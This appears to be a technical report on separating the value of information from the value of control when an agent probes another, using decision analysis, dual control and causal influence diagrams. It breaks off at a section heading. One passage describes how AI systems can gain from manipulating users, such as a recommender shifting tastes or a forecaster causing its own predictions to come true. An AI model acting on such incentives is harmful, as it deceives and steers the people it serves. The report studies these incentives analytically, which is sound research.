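# Separating the value of information from the value of control when probing other agents

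## What a probe reveals and what it changes

A probe is an action that an agent chooses at least partly to learn something about another agent from its response. A buyer who opens with a very low offer learns from the reply how badly the seller needs the money. A driver who edges towards the next lane learns whether the car behind will make room. The prober is the agent that acts, and the co-player is the agent that responds. The co-player may be a person, a program or a learning system.

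Probes also affect the agent being probed. The low offer may insult the seller, who then holds out for more than she would have taken from a politer buyer, or it may frighten her into dropping the price. Either way, the offer has both taught the buyer something about her and changed her behavior, and his later gains may come partly from each. Control engineers, game theorists and AI researchers have all faced versions of the question of whether a designer can reward an agent for what its probes reveal without also rewarding it for what they change.

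Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, surveyed how artificial agents predict other agents and listed safe exploration among nine open problems. An agent can improve its predictions by acting to explore another's behaviour, but they warned that such actions "may modify the behaviour of the modelled agents in unintended ways". Carmel and Markovitch had raised the problem in 1998, and few researchers had taken it up since. In all the solutions the survey found, the agent considers what might follow from each available action and estimates the value of the resulting information, a computation that grows exponentially and soon becomes infeasible. Experimental design and other neighbouring fields offer limited help, because their experimenters usually know beforehand what an experiment costs and which results are possible. An agent that provokes a co-player does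 not know the long-run harm the provocation will cause, and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes.

### Types and dispositions

A probe often alters something other than what the prober wants to learn. The co-player's *type* is the fixed fact about it that the prober wants to learn, and the probe cannot change it. The co-player's *disposition* is the changeable state that governs its later behaviour, and a probe may alter it. The seller's type is the lowest price she would have accepted on the day she put her house on the market, while her disposition is how accommodating she feels on the morning after the low offer. Often the type is the disposition the co-player started with, so the two are the same until somebody acts.

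Decision analysts call the property that sets a type apart *unresponsiveness*. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define a variable as unresponsive to a decision if it would take the same value whatever the decision-maker chose. In their example, a doctor who assigns patients to a drug does not affect their genotype, so genotype is unresponsive to the assignment. If the doctor could also use gene therapy, genotype would become responsive. What counts as fixed therefore depends on the actions available, and a stronger probe may change a fact about a co-player that a weaker one cannot change.

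Much of the literature on modelling other agents does not distinguish between what a probe reveals and what it changes. Early methods assumed that the modelled agent's behaviour never changes, which spared their designers from having to track changes. Albrecht and Stone found the assumption still common in 2018, although people and learning programs plainly violate it. Under that assumption, a probe can reveal an agent's behaviour but not change it, so the model cannot represent steering.

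The word "type" also has a wider use in this literature. In type-based reasoning, an agent keeps a list of complete hypotheses about how a co-player makes decisions and updates the probability of each as it watches. A hypothesis can map the entire history of the interaction to the co-player's next action, so "stands firm until someone challenges it, and afterwards usually gives way" describes one unchanging type. This usage is valid and predicts the same behaviour, but the question about rewards remains, because a prober can still profit by moving the co-player into the part of its behavioural rule that is more profitable for the prober. The narrower sense of "type" is more useful here because it keeps type and disposition apart, which makes that profit visible.

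### Why reward learning and not steering

A designer might have reasons largely unrelated to efficiency for wanting an agent that learns about others but gains nothing by changing them. A service that recommends articles, for example, serves a reader well by finding out what she likes. But it could collect the same clicks by shifting her tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply, and a reward that counts clicks would be the same in both cases. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research collaboration, the Causal Incentives Working Group, list user manipulation among the problems that researchers have analysed by asking what a system stands to gain from control. They say the value of control matters for safety because it shows which parts of the world an agent would influence if it could.

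Even rewarding an agent only for accuracy does not separate the value of information from the value of control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system whose reward depends only on whether its answers turn out to be correct. If people trust the system and it forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, the forecast may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy, which earns the system its reward. A reward that the designers intended for knowledge of the world therefore also rewards the system for making its answers come true.

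Steering can also spoil the measurement. If a prober turns a stubborn co-player into a compliant one, the prober's record accurately describes only how the co-player behaved before the change, and a third party who uses it to predict the next encounter will predict incorrectly.

Influence is not bad in general. A tutoring program, for example, has to find out what a student misunderstands in order to correct it. Separating the value of information from the value of control matters when the agent has no business setting the co-player's disposition, as with a voter or a business rival. Forbidding probes would protect such co-players, but the agent would lose everything it could have learned by probing. Another option is to let the agent probe but give it an objective that does not reward its influence. Judging whether such an objective gives up much requires knowing how much learning and steering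 are each worth.

### The clairvoyant and the wizard

The *value of information* is how much more a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning a variable's value before deciding. Howard (1966) made this exact by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity. The offer is worth the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. The price is agreed before the clairvoyant answers, so the decision-maker has to average over the possible answers using its present probabilities. The value therefore depends on what the decision-maker can do with the answer. Howard contrasted this with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the information in an event depends only on its probability. By Shannon's measure, losing one's fortune on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally likely.

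*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With only a forecast, the person can expect a utility of 77. Knowing the actual weather would raise that to 91, so the information is worth 14. It follows from the definition that the value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore it, and that it is zero if the best action would be the same whatever the answer. The value of perfect information is also the most that any imperfect source, such as a noisy sensor, could be worth.

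Extra information can lower expected utility when other agents adapt, as Everitt and colleagues note in their post for the working group. For example, an adversary who knows that its opponent is better informed may behave more cautiously. The rule that information never hurts assumes that the rest of the world stays the same.

The textbook's definition of the value of information about a variable also applies only to decisions that do not affect that variable. The co-player's later disposition depends on whether the prober decides to probe, so nobody can tell the prober what it will be before that decision. The definition does apply to the co-player's type, which the decision does not affect.

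The *value of control* is how much more a decision-maker can expect to gain if it can set a variable. Shachter and Heckerman replace the clairvoyant with a wizard, who sets the variable as the decision-maker likes but reveals nothing. The value of control is the most the decision-maker should pay the wizard. Shachter and Heckerman credit the measure to a 1990 paper by James Matheson, and cite Shachter's 1986 work on evaluating the diagrams used to compute such values.

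Learning that a variable has a desirable value can have very different consequences from setting it to that value. Shachter and Heckerman use income tax as an example. Someone who could choose to pay no tax would be richer, but someone who learns that he will pay none this year has probably lost his job. They also cite the story of the monkey's paw, whose owner wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The value of control assumes a wizard who changes only the chosen variable, whereas real actions, including probes, usually affect other variables too.

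Control can even have negative value if it destroys a source of information. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent must decide whether to call for help when there may be a fire, and it may check for smoke first. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent instead controls whether there is smoke, without being able to see whether there is fire, its expected utility falls to −23.2, because it can no longer learn anything about the fire from the smoke. A prober that pushes every co-player into the same behaviour before it starts watching has the same problem.

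Some control is valuable only for the information it provides. Shachter and Heckerman observe that setting a sales forecast to "highest demand" does not help a shopkeeper, because the forecast does not affect what customers buy. Improving the forecast's accuracy does help, and if the forecast can be made perfect, controlling it is worth exactly as much as clairvoyance about demand. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction for a program that recommends how much a user should eat. Better firmware for the step counter would help by giving the program better information, while more exercise would help by making the user fitter. They add that one intervention can do both. A probe does both if it reveals a co-player's type and changes its disposition.

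### A firm or yielding co-player

The following example and all figures computed from it are original to this report. A co-player is either firm or yielding, and the prober considers each equally likely. The prober will later choose between sharing and pressing. Sharing gives the prober a payoff of 6 whatever the co-player's disposition. Pressing gives 10 against a yielding co-player and 0 against a firm one.

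| Prober's later move | Firm disposition | Yielding disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 6 | 6 |
| Press | 0 | 10 |

With no help, pressing brings ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average, so the prober shares and gets 6. More generally, pressing beats sharing only when the probability that the other agent is disposed to yield is above 0.6.

If a clairvoyant reveals the co-player's type and nothing alters the co-player afterwards, the prober presses when the co-player is yielding and shares when it is firm, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Without this information the prober would share and get 6, so the information is worth 8 − 6 = 2. If a wizard instead sets the co-player's disposition to yielding, the prober presses every time and gets 10, so control is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Learning that the co-player is yielding is worth 4 to the prober, because it presses instead of sharing, but learning that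 the co-player is firm is worth nothing, because the prober would have shared anyway. Information is therefore worth half as much as control, since the co-player is yielding only half the time unless the wizard intervenes.

Actual probes are cruder than either. Suppose the prober can issue a challenge before the later stage. Issuing it reduces the prober's payoff by 1. The co-player's reaction reveals its type perfectly, and being challenged then has a 0.8 probability of turning a firm co-player into a yielding one. A yielding co-player stays yielding.

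We can see what each effect contributes by switching the other off. If the challenge only reveals the co-player's type, the prober expects 8, the same as with the clairvoyant. If the challenge only changes the co-player, because the prober never sees the reaction, the co-player yields with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. That is well above 0.6, so the prober presses and expects 9. With both effects on, the prober presses against a yielding type and gets 10. It also presses against a firm type, since pressing yields an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 and sharing yields 6. The average is again 9.

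| Effects of the challenge | Best later move | Expected payoff before the cost | Gain over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Share | 6 | 0 |
| Revelation only | Press if yielding, share if firm | 8 | 2 |
| Change only | Press | 9 | 3 |
| Revelation and change | Press | 9 | 3 |

The real challenge gives the prober a net payoff of 8, 2 more than it would get by sharing without a challenge, so a prober that maximises its expected payoff will issue it.

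### Why no single split follows

Alone, the revelation is worth 2 and the change is worth 3, but together they are worth 3, not 5. After the change, pressing is the best move against everybody, so knowing the type can't improve any of the prober's remaining decisions.

The prober's gain of 3 can be divided between information and control by adding the two effects one at a time, but the division depends on the order. If the revelation is added first, it raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8, and the change then raises it from 8 to 9, so information is credited with 2 and control with 1. If the change is added first, it raises the payoff from 6 to 9 and the revelation then adds nothing, so control is credited with 3 and information with 0. The Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint gain, averages over the two orders and gives information 1 and control 2. All three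 divisions add up to 3, and each uses the same payoffs and probabilities correctly.

Howard's original paper contains a related result for two pieces of information rather than information and control. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Howard calculated that learning the cost would add 1/96 and learning the rival bid would add 27/96, while learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum. Each fact makes the other more useful, since a company that knows both never takes a contract at a loss. In the firm-or-yielding example, information and control make each other less useful, so the total is less than the sum. Whether the total is more or less than the sum depends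 on the decision at hand, so no general correction can restore additivity.

The gain also depends on how likely the challenge is to turn a firm co-player into a yielding one. The next table varies that chance and keeps the rest of the example the same. Gains are again measured over the original 6, before subtracting the cost of the challenge.

| Chance of turning a firm co-player | Revelation only | Change only | Both |
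|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At 0.2 the values do add up, but only because the change is too weak to ever make it worth pressing against a firm type. Perfect control would be worth 4, but this imperfect control is worth nothing. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) proposes models of imperfect intervention to prevent bad advice in cases such as this, where perfect control is valuable and slightly imperfect control is not. At 0.4 an uninformed prober gains 1 from the change, while an informed one gains nothing from it because it knows which co-players are firm and does better by sharing with them. At 0.6 the whole gain of 2 is attributed to whichever effect is counted first, and none to the other.

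The gain from probing also depends on exactly what the challenge reveals. In the example, the prober learns what disposition the co-player had before the challenge, but not whether the challenge changed it. If the prober could also observe the disposition afterwards, it would press against the nine co-players in ten that are then yielding and share with the tenth, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The total gain would be 3.6 instead of 3. The extra 0.6 is the value of information about a disposition that the prober helped to bring about, and it is unclear whether a designer who wants to reward only learning should reward this gain too.

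The choice of split can change whether such a designer's prober issues a challenge. Suppose that in the original challenge, which has a 0.8 chance of turning a firm co-player and a cost of 1, the prober receives credit only for information but bears the whole cost. If information is counted first, the prober earns 2 − 1 = 1 and issues the challenge. If control is counted first, it earns 0 − 1 = −1 and refrains. Under the average it earns exactly 0 and is indifferent. The payoffs cannot settle which rule is right, because the rules measure different things. Counting information first gives the value the revelation would have had if the co-player had stayed as it was, while counting control first gives its value when the co-player is going to change regardless. A designer who objects to steering has grounds for counting information first, but those grounds come from the objection to steering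 and have to be argued for as such.

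## A controller that must learn the system it steers

Control engineers studied how to probe machines long before AI researchers studied how to probe co-players. A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a system and chooses an input to it, such as the fuel fed to a furnace. If its designers do not know how strongly the furnace responds to fuel, every input both changes the temperature and provides evidence about the response. In 1960 the Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum named the task of choosing such inputs *dual control*. Engineers have never needed to remove the reward for steering, because nobody objects to a controller steering a furnace, but they have had to work out how much of an input's value comes from the information it provides.

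### Feldbaum's problem

In *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control*, Santamaría and Ram paraphrase Feldbaum as saying that a controller's actions must partly investigate the system and partly direct it. A hurried controller acts before it understands the system well enough to justify its actions, while an overcautious one studies the system for so long that it fails at its task.

In the usual formulation, the system has a *state*, such as a temperature or a position, and the next state depends on the current state, the input, random noise and some unknown constants called *parameters*. Each step incurs a penalty, usually the squared distance from a target plus a term for large inputs, and the controller tries to minimise the expected total. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) describes Feldbaum's idea as treating the unknown parameters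 as extra parts of the state that the controller cannot measure directly. Learning and steering then become the single problem of controlling this enlarged system under uncertainty.

Dynamic programming solves this problem in principle by working backwards from the last step. There, it finds the best input for every possible *information state*, a summary of everything the controller has observed and done. This gives the *cost-to-go*, the lowest cost the controller can expect from each information state. At each earlier step, the best input minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go from the next step. Because the cost-to-go assumes that the controller will make good use of later measurements, this sum already includes the benefit of making those measurements more informative.

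Tse (1974) remarked in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that these equations solve the problem in theory, but that the practical difficulties begin there. The information state either has infinitely many dimensions or grows with every observation. The cost-to-go usually has no formula, so one would have to tabulate it, and the table of best inputs would be too large to store. Klenske and Hennig consider the easiest case, a system with one state, one unknown parameter and two inputs to choose, and even there the expected cost of the first input has no closed form. They estimated it by random sampling, and knew of no successful use of sampling over longer horizons when the state is continuous.

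### When learning does not affect the choice of input

Much of the early theory looked for systems in which the controller could ignore the value of learning. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) distinguished two kinds of controller. A feedback controller uses past measurements but plans as though no more were coming, so it learns only by accident. A closed-loop controller also accounts for the measurements it expects to make later, so it can learn on purpose.

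A controller can learn on purpose only if its actions have a *dual effect*, meaning that they change future uncertainty as well as the future state. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) restates the 1974 definition precisely. The controller estimates the state from its measurements, and there is no dual effect of second order if the covariance of the estimation error, which measures its spread, is the same whatever inputs the controller has applied. Engineers call a system with no dual effect *neutral*. A neutral co-player would reveal just as much about itself whatever the prober did, so there would be no point in probing it.

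*Certainty equivalence* holds if the best controller uses the rule that would be best with a perfectly measured, noise-free state, with its estimate in place of the true state. *Separation* is a weaker property, which requires the best input to depend on the observations only through the estimate of the state but allows the rule to differ from the noise-free one. Either property lets engineers design the estimator and the controller separately.

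The standard example of a neutral system has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, linear measurements with Gaussian noise, and no unknown parameters. An input moves the true state and the estimate by the same known amount, so the estimation error doesn't change. Certainty equivalence holds, and the controller gains nothing by experimenting.

Bar-Shalom and Tse claimed that in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, even those with non-linear sensors, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if there is no dual effect of second order. The source of the dual effect does not matter. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that it could be a non-linear sensor or one that is noisier in some states than in others.

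Derpich and Yüksel confirmed one half of this result, that a system with no dual effect is certainty equivalent, but they found an error in the proof of the converse and constructed a counterexample. In their example the controller has no information at the first step, and its best guess of the state is zero. At the next step a sensor will report only whether the state is positive or negative. The certainty-equivalent input is zero, and zero also makes the sensor most informative, because the two readings are then equally likely. The controller would learn less from any other input, so there is a dual effect and the controller could choose its input in order to learn. But the best input is the same as it would be if learning had no value.

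### A system with an unknown gain

A small example separates an input's value for steering a system from its value for learning about it. Suppose the next state is x + b·u + noise, where x is the current state, u is the input and the noise has variance 1. The target state is zero. The controller doesn't know the gain b, which is how strongly the system responds to the input, and its belief about b has mean 1 and variance 1. The loss is the squared state, with no penalty on inputs. The figures below come from putting these numbers into Klenske and Hennig's formulas.

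At x = 1, a certainty-equivalent controller assumes b is exactly 1 and applies u = −1, which would bring the state to zero if the assumption were right. But the expected squared next state is (1 + u)² + u² + 1. The middle term appears because the input multiplies an uncertain gain, so a larger input makes the next state more uncertain. The sum is smallest at u = −0.5. Engineers call a controller that minimises this one-step cost *cautious*.

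After seeing the next state, the controller updates its belief about b, and the variance falls from 1 to 1/(1 + u²).

| Controller at x = 1 | Input | Expected squared next state | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| No input | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The certainty-equivalent controller does worse on the next step but learns more about the gain, although its rule attaches no value to learning. The variance depends only on the size of the input u, while steering also depends on its sign. An input of +1 would therefore be exactly as informative as −1, but it would push the state away from the target and raise the expected squared state to 6.

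At x = 0 the cautious controller applies no input and learns nothing about the gain b. If noise then moves the state, the controller has to respond with an estimate of b that is no better than before. High uncertainty can have a similar effect even when the state is far from the target. If the variance of b were 100 instead of 1, the cautious input at x = 1 would be only about −0.01, and the variance would fall only to about 99. Engineers call this cycle, in which uncertainty keeps the input too small to reduce the uncertainty much, the *turn-off phenomenon*.

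A controller at x = 0 should not always probe. With the original numbers, a new calculation puts the expected sum of squared states over two steps at 2.5 if the first input is zero and about 3.06 if it is 0.5, assuming the best second input in both cases. The probe improves the estimate of b, but it also pushes the state off target, and one remaining step is too few for the better estimate to make up for that. The answer can change with a different belief about the gain. In the two-step example that Klenske and Hennig plotted, the average cost was lowest at first inputs on either side of zero, so the best controller did probe.

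### Caution and probing as separate terms

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, showed how to identify these competing considerations within a single cost. For each input it considers, their controller computes a nominal path, the course the system would follow if there were no noise and the controller's current estimates were right. It then approximates the future cost near that path with a quadratic function and calculates how well later inputs could correct deviations from the path. The approximate cost has three parts.

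The deterministic part is the cost of the nominal path. The *caution* term covers the current estimation error and later noise. The present input cannot reduce these uncertainties, but it does affect how much they add to the cost. In the gain example, a larger input magnified the uncertainty about b. The *probing* term covers the estimation error that will remain after future measurements. It multiplies the expected size of that error by a weight that measures how much the cost would fall if the error were smaller, which is approximately the value of information. The controller searches for the input that minimises the sum of all three.

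Bar-Shalom and Tse tried this on a system whose state drifts upwards unless the controller opposes it. In their first case, the next state is 0.7x + b·u + 3.5 plus noise, the state starts at zero, and the unknown gain b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. The controller chooses two inputs, and its cost function penalizes both squared states and squared inputs. The deterministic part of the cost is lowest at a first input of 2.53, which is the certainty-equivalent choice. As the first input grows, the caution term rises faster than the probing term falls, so the sum of the three terms is lowest at a smaller input, 1.33.

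They then compared this controller with several others over seven cases. They ran 10,000 simulations for each first input and searched for the true optimum in the same way. One of the others, the open-loop-optimal feedback controller, accounts for current uncertainty but chooses its inputs as if no more learning would occur, much like the cautious controller above. Each entry below gives the first input, then the average cost.

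| Case | Certainty equivalent | Open-loop-optimal feedback | Caution and probing | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: gain has mean −0.5 | 2.53; 18.16 | 1.71; 17.24 | 1.33; 17.35 | 1.63; 17.23 |
| II: as I, with cheaper inputs | 5.30; 17.18 | 2.69; 12.53 | 2.00; 12.65 | 2.46; 12.50 |
| IV: as II, but gain has mean 0 | 0; 24.10 | 0; 24.10 | 2.40; 18.70 | 1.67; 17.60 |

In six of the seven cases, the controller with a probing term did slightly worse than the open-loop-optimal controller, which gave no weight to learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to accidental learning. Pushing against the drift, which the controller has to do anyway, yields some information about the gain, so a deliberate probe adds little.

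Case IV is different because the gain is as likely to be positive as negative. An input's direct effects cancel out on average, so the only reason to apply one is to learn which way the system responds. A controller that could not learn would do best to apply no input. Two other adaptive controllers in the comparison, designed by Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, also applied none. Applying no input gives a loss of 24.10, and the optimum is 17.60. The difference of 6.50 is the value of the information from the best probe, minus the loss the probe itself causes. Information and control are easy to separate here because the probe has no expected benefit as steering. Most probes of a co-player are more like the other six cases, in which the same action both helps steer the system and provides useful information about it.

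The method was practical for modest problems even in the 1970s. A run of 20 steps with three states and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe. But the three terms are approximations around a nominal path, so the estimated value of probing depends partly on which path the designer uses.

### Rewarding information directly or through its use

Engineers distinguish two broad ways of getting a controller to probe. In *explicit* dual control, the designer adds a term to the objective, called an information bonus, that rewards reducing uncertainty. In *implicit* dual control, the controller approximates the dynamic programming calculation without such a bonus, so information has value only if it improves the controller's later performance.

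Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give a typical explicit objective:

total cost = task cost + λ × information cost

The information cost becomes more negative as the predicted observations reveal more about the unknown parameters, and λ sets how much weight the designer gives it. At λ = 0 the controller learns only by accident. In experiments with moving vehicles and a pendulum, raising λ reduced the error in the estimated parameters and improved predictions on data the controller had not seen.

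An explicit bonus rewards useless information as well as useful information, although it seems to suit a designer who wants to reward only learning, since the designer can read and adjust the information term directly. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) criticises an earlier explicit method for robots that must see where they are going, because the method kept acting to reduce uncertainty even where this did not affect performance. An implicit controller would slow down to look round a corner only if what it might see could change its route. In the firm-or-yielding example, an information bonus would reward the prober for discovering the co-player's type even when the challenge is strong enough to make that knowledge useless, whereas an implicit method would then value the discovery at zero.

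The bonus also leaves the incentive to steer in place. As long as the task cost stays in the objective, the controller benefits from moving the state, and the bonus only adds a second reason to act. Without the task cost, the controller would gather information regardless of the harm it did to the system.

### What exact solutions show

For a few very simple systems, researchers have recently been able to separate the value of learning exactly. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solved a two-step problem in which the best input would be −θ if the controller knew the parameter θ. Each input u produces a noisy measurement of θ·u, so a larger input teaches more. If the controller's belief about θ has mean m and variance P, its best first input minimises

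u² + 2mu + P/(1 + Pu²)

The first two terms are the part of the immediate cost that depends on the input, and their sum is smallest at u = −m, the certainty-equivalent choice. The last term is the variance remaining after the measurement, and it shrinks as the input moves away from zero.

If m = 0, the certainty-equivalent input is zero. With P = 4, the expression then equals 4, but an input of about 0.87 in either direction reduces it to 1.75, of which 0.75 comes from the input itself and 1 is the remaining variance. If P is 1 or less, any probe increases the expression. The controller therefore stops probing once P is low enough, and the designer doesn't have to set a schedule for it.

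After the first step, the lowest expected remaining cost is m² + 2P, where m and P are the updated mean and variance. A measurement that reduces P also makes the mean more likely to move, and on average m² rises by exactly as much as P falls. The average of m² + P is therefore the same whatever the controller does, so its only reason to experiment is to reduce the second P. That P is also the value of having Howard's clairvoyant reveal θ, since the expected cost with θ known would be m² + P.

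In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) generalised this division. For the same kind of measurement, they showed how to split a cost-to-go function that meets some smoothness conditions into one part that no input can change on average and another that contains the entire incentive to explore. A function J(m, P) belongs wholly to the first part exactly when it satisfies a heat equation, in which the rate at which J changes with P equals half its second derivative with respect to m. If J satisfies this equation, certainty equivalence gives the best input at that step, even though the input still changes how much the controller will know. Their result covers a single step of the dynamic programming calculation and does not establish the best policy over many steps.

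The division is exact partly because the system has no state that carries over from one period to the next. An input affects only the cost of one period and what the controller knows afterwards. In the earlier gain example, the input also determined the system's next state, so the cost of a probe and the benefit of the information it produced both depended on that state.

Longer problems remain difficult. Wang, Colin and colleagues approximated them by solving the two-step problem again at every step. They found the results over ten steps encouraging, but warned that no approximate method is guaranteed to beat the others every time. For an infinite horizon, *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) uses a substitute model that replaces the Gaussian noise with noise that takes only countably many values. It proves that optimal policies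 exist for this model and that standard algorithms converge to the lowest cost, but leaves open how close the model's solutions are to those of the original problem.

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, planned for the worst case, as if an opponent chose both the disturbances and the unknown parameters, so he needed no probabilities over the parameters. He found an explicit solution for a linear system with a single input. The controller adds a random component to its input while it has too little data, and becomes certainty equivalent once it has enough.

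### Unknowns that react to the controller

When the system is a co-player, the unknown parameter corresponds to the co-player's type, and researchers have used dual control to learn how other drivers behave. Caution also applies, because a prober that does not know how strongly a co-player will react has reason to start with something mild. Although the terms can be separated on paper, the optimal controller adds them all into a single cost-to-go and chooses the input with the lowest total, so it will choose a less informative probe if that probe steers well enough.

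The theory also usually assumes that the unknown parameter does not react to the input. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, the gain is constant. Tse allowed parameters to drift over time, but by a fixed rule that does not depend on the input. Palafox and colleagues make the same assumption even in experiments where an evader learns a pursuer's preferences. The pursuer responds to every move the evader makes, but its preferences stay the same however the evader treats it. In the terms used for co-players, the pursuer has a type but no changeable disposition.

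Testing a person may change how they behave. If a driver becomes more defensive each time another car edges towards her, a controller that assumes a fixed parameter will treat early and late observations as evidence about the same quantity. Its estimate will then match neither how she drove before the testing nor how she drives after it.

Feldbaum's framework can represent such a driver. The unknown parameters are already part of the enlarged state, so a designer can let them depend on the input, and dynamic programming still applies in principle. But the controller will then also steer the parameters whenever that lowers its loss.

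Another new calculation, using the gain example, shows why. When one step remains, the part of the expected cost that depends on the controller's belief about the gain is x²·P/(P + m²), where m and P are the mean and variance of that belief. At x = 1, with m and P both equal to 1, this part of the cost is ½. If a probe halves the variance and happens to leave the mean at 1, it falls to ⅓. It also falls to ⅓ if a probe teaches the controller nothing but makes the system more responsive, raising the mean gain from 1 to √2. The two probes are worth the same to the controller, although one informed it and the other changed the system. To reward only one of them, a designer has to look at how each probe lowered the cost, which the cost-to-go does not show.

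## A probe drawn as a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. It separates the routes by which an action affects the agent's reward, whereas a cost-to-go adds all the action's benefits into one number. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to define value of information, value of control and a third concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, and proved a test for each that requires only the diagram. The tests show that a prober has no incentive to control a co-player's type but may have one to control its disposition, and that learning from the co-player's response counts as a way of controlling it.

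### Reading the arrows

The diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for a part of its reward, and a chance node for anything else that can vary. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent sees that variable before choosing. Arrows never form a loop, and none leave a utility node. A *policy* is a rule that gives a choice for everything the agent might see, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest expected total reward.

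In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn with a sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and how green the grass is, and the sprinkler also affects the grass. Mr Jones cares about the grass, and before deciding he sees the forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The diagram therefore has information links from the forecast and the newspaper to the sprinkler decision, but none from the weather.

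A causal influence diagram can show that the weather affects the grass, but not by how much. Many sets of probabilities and payoffs therefore fit the same arrows. A diagram *admits* an incentive if the incentive exists under at least one of these sets.

The firm-or-yielding example has six main variables. The diagram below and everything derived from it are new applications of the published tests.

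| Variable | Kind of node | What directly affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Probe | Decision | Nothing, since the prober has seen nothing yet |
| Response | Chance | Probe and type |
| Disposition | Chance | Probe and type |
| Later move | Decision | Response |
| Reward | Utility | Disposition and later move |

The cost of the challenge is a separate utility node whose only incoming arrow comes from the probe. This node does not affect the results for the other variables.

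The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover only one decision, but the prober makes two, the probe and a later move. Everitt and colleagues mention an established workaround, which is to fix the policy for the later decision. The later move then becomes a chance node that depends on the response in a known way, and the probe is the only decision left. The later move can be analysed in the same way by holding the probe fixed instead.

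### What the prober would like to know

A causal influence diagram represents Howard's clairvoyant as an extra arrow, called an information link, from a variable to a decision. The variable has value of information for that decision if the agent can expect a higher reward with the link than without it. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of them would create a cycle.

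The test depends on how information travels through the diagram. It can travel against the arrows as well as along them, since wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is evidence of wet ground, but some things block it:

- Along the path type → disposition → reward, the type is evidence about the reward until the disposition is known, and adds nothing along that path afterwards.
- Along response ← type → disposition, the response is evidence about the disposition until the type is known.
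- Along probe → response ← type, the probe and the type are unrelated until somebody sees the response. After that, each is evidence about the other. A co-player that gave way to a mild challenge is more likely to be yielding by type than one that gave way to a fierce challenge.

Two variables are *d-separated* if something blocks every path between them. To test a variable for value of information, one adds an information link from it to the decision. The diagram admits value of information if at least one reward that the decision can affect is not d-separated from the variable, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.

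If the variable is d-separated from those rewards, it does not improve the agent's predictions of them, so the best choice is the same whatever its value. This half of the theorem was already known. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues had to show that an open path can always make the variable useful. They constructed a model in which the agent is rewarded for matching a hidden random value and cannot work out that value without the variable. Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof from 1999 had shown only that the reward could depend on the variable, which does not guarantee that knowing the variable would improve the agent's decision.

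In the lawn example, the weather and the forecast pass the test and the newspaper fails. In the probe diagram, the type passes, because the path type → disposition → reward is open when the prober decides whether to probe. Suppose the prober's fixed policy is to press only if a challenge makes the co-player give way, and to share otherwise. If the prober knew the type beforehand, it could skip challenging firm co-players, which would raise its expected net payoff from 7 to 7.5.

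The type also has value of information for the later move. The response does too, but only as a substitute for the type. A prober that knew the type and remembered its own probe would gain nothing from the response, because those two facts block every path from the response to the reward. If the response also showed whether the challenge had changed the co-player, the diagram would need an arrow from disposition to response, and the response would be useful even to that prober.

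The disposition is downstream of the probe but not of the later move, so it can have value of information only for the later move. In the example, that value was the extra 0.6 the prober gained by seeing the disposition after the challenge.

### What the prober would like to set

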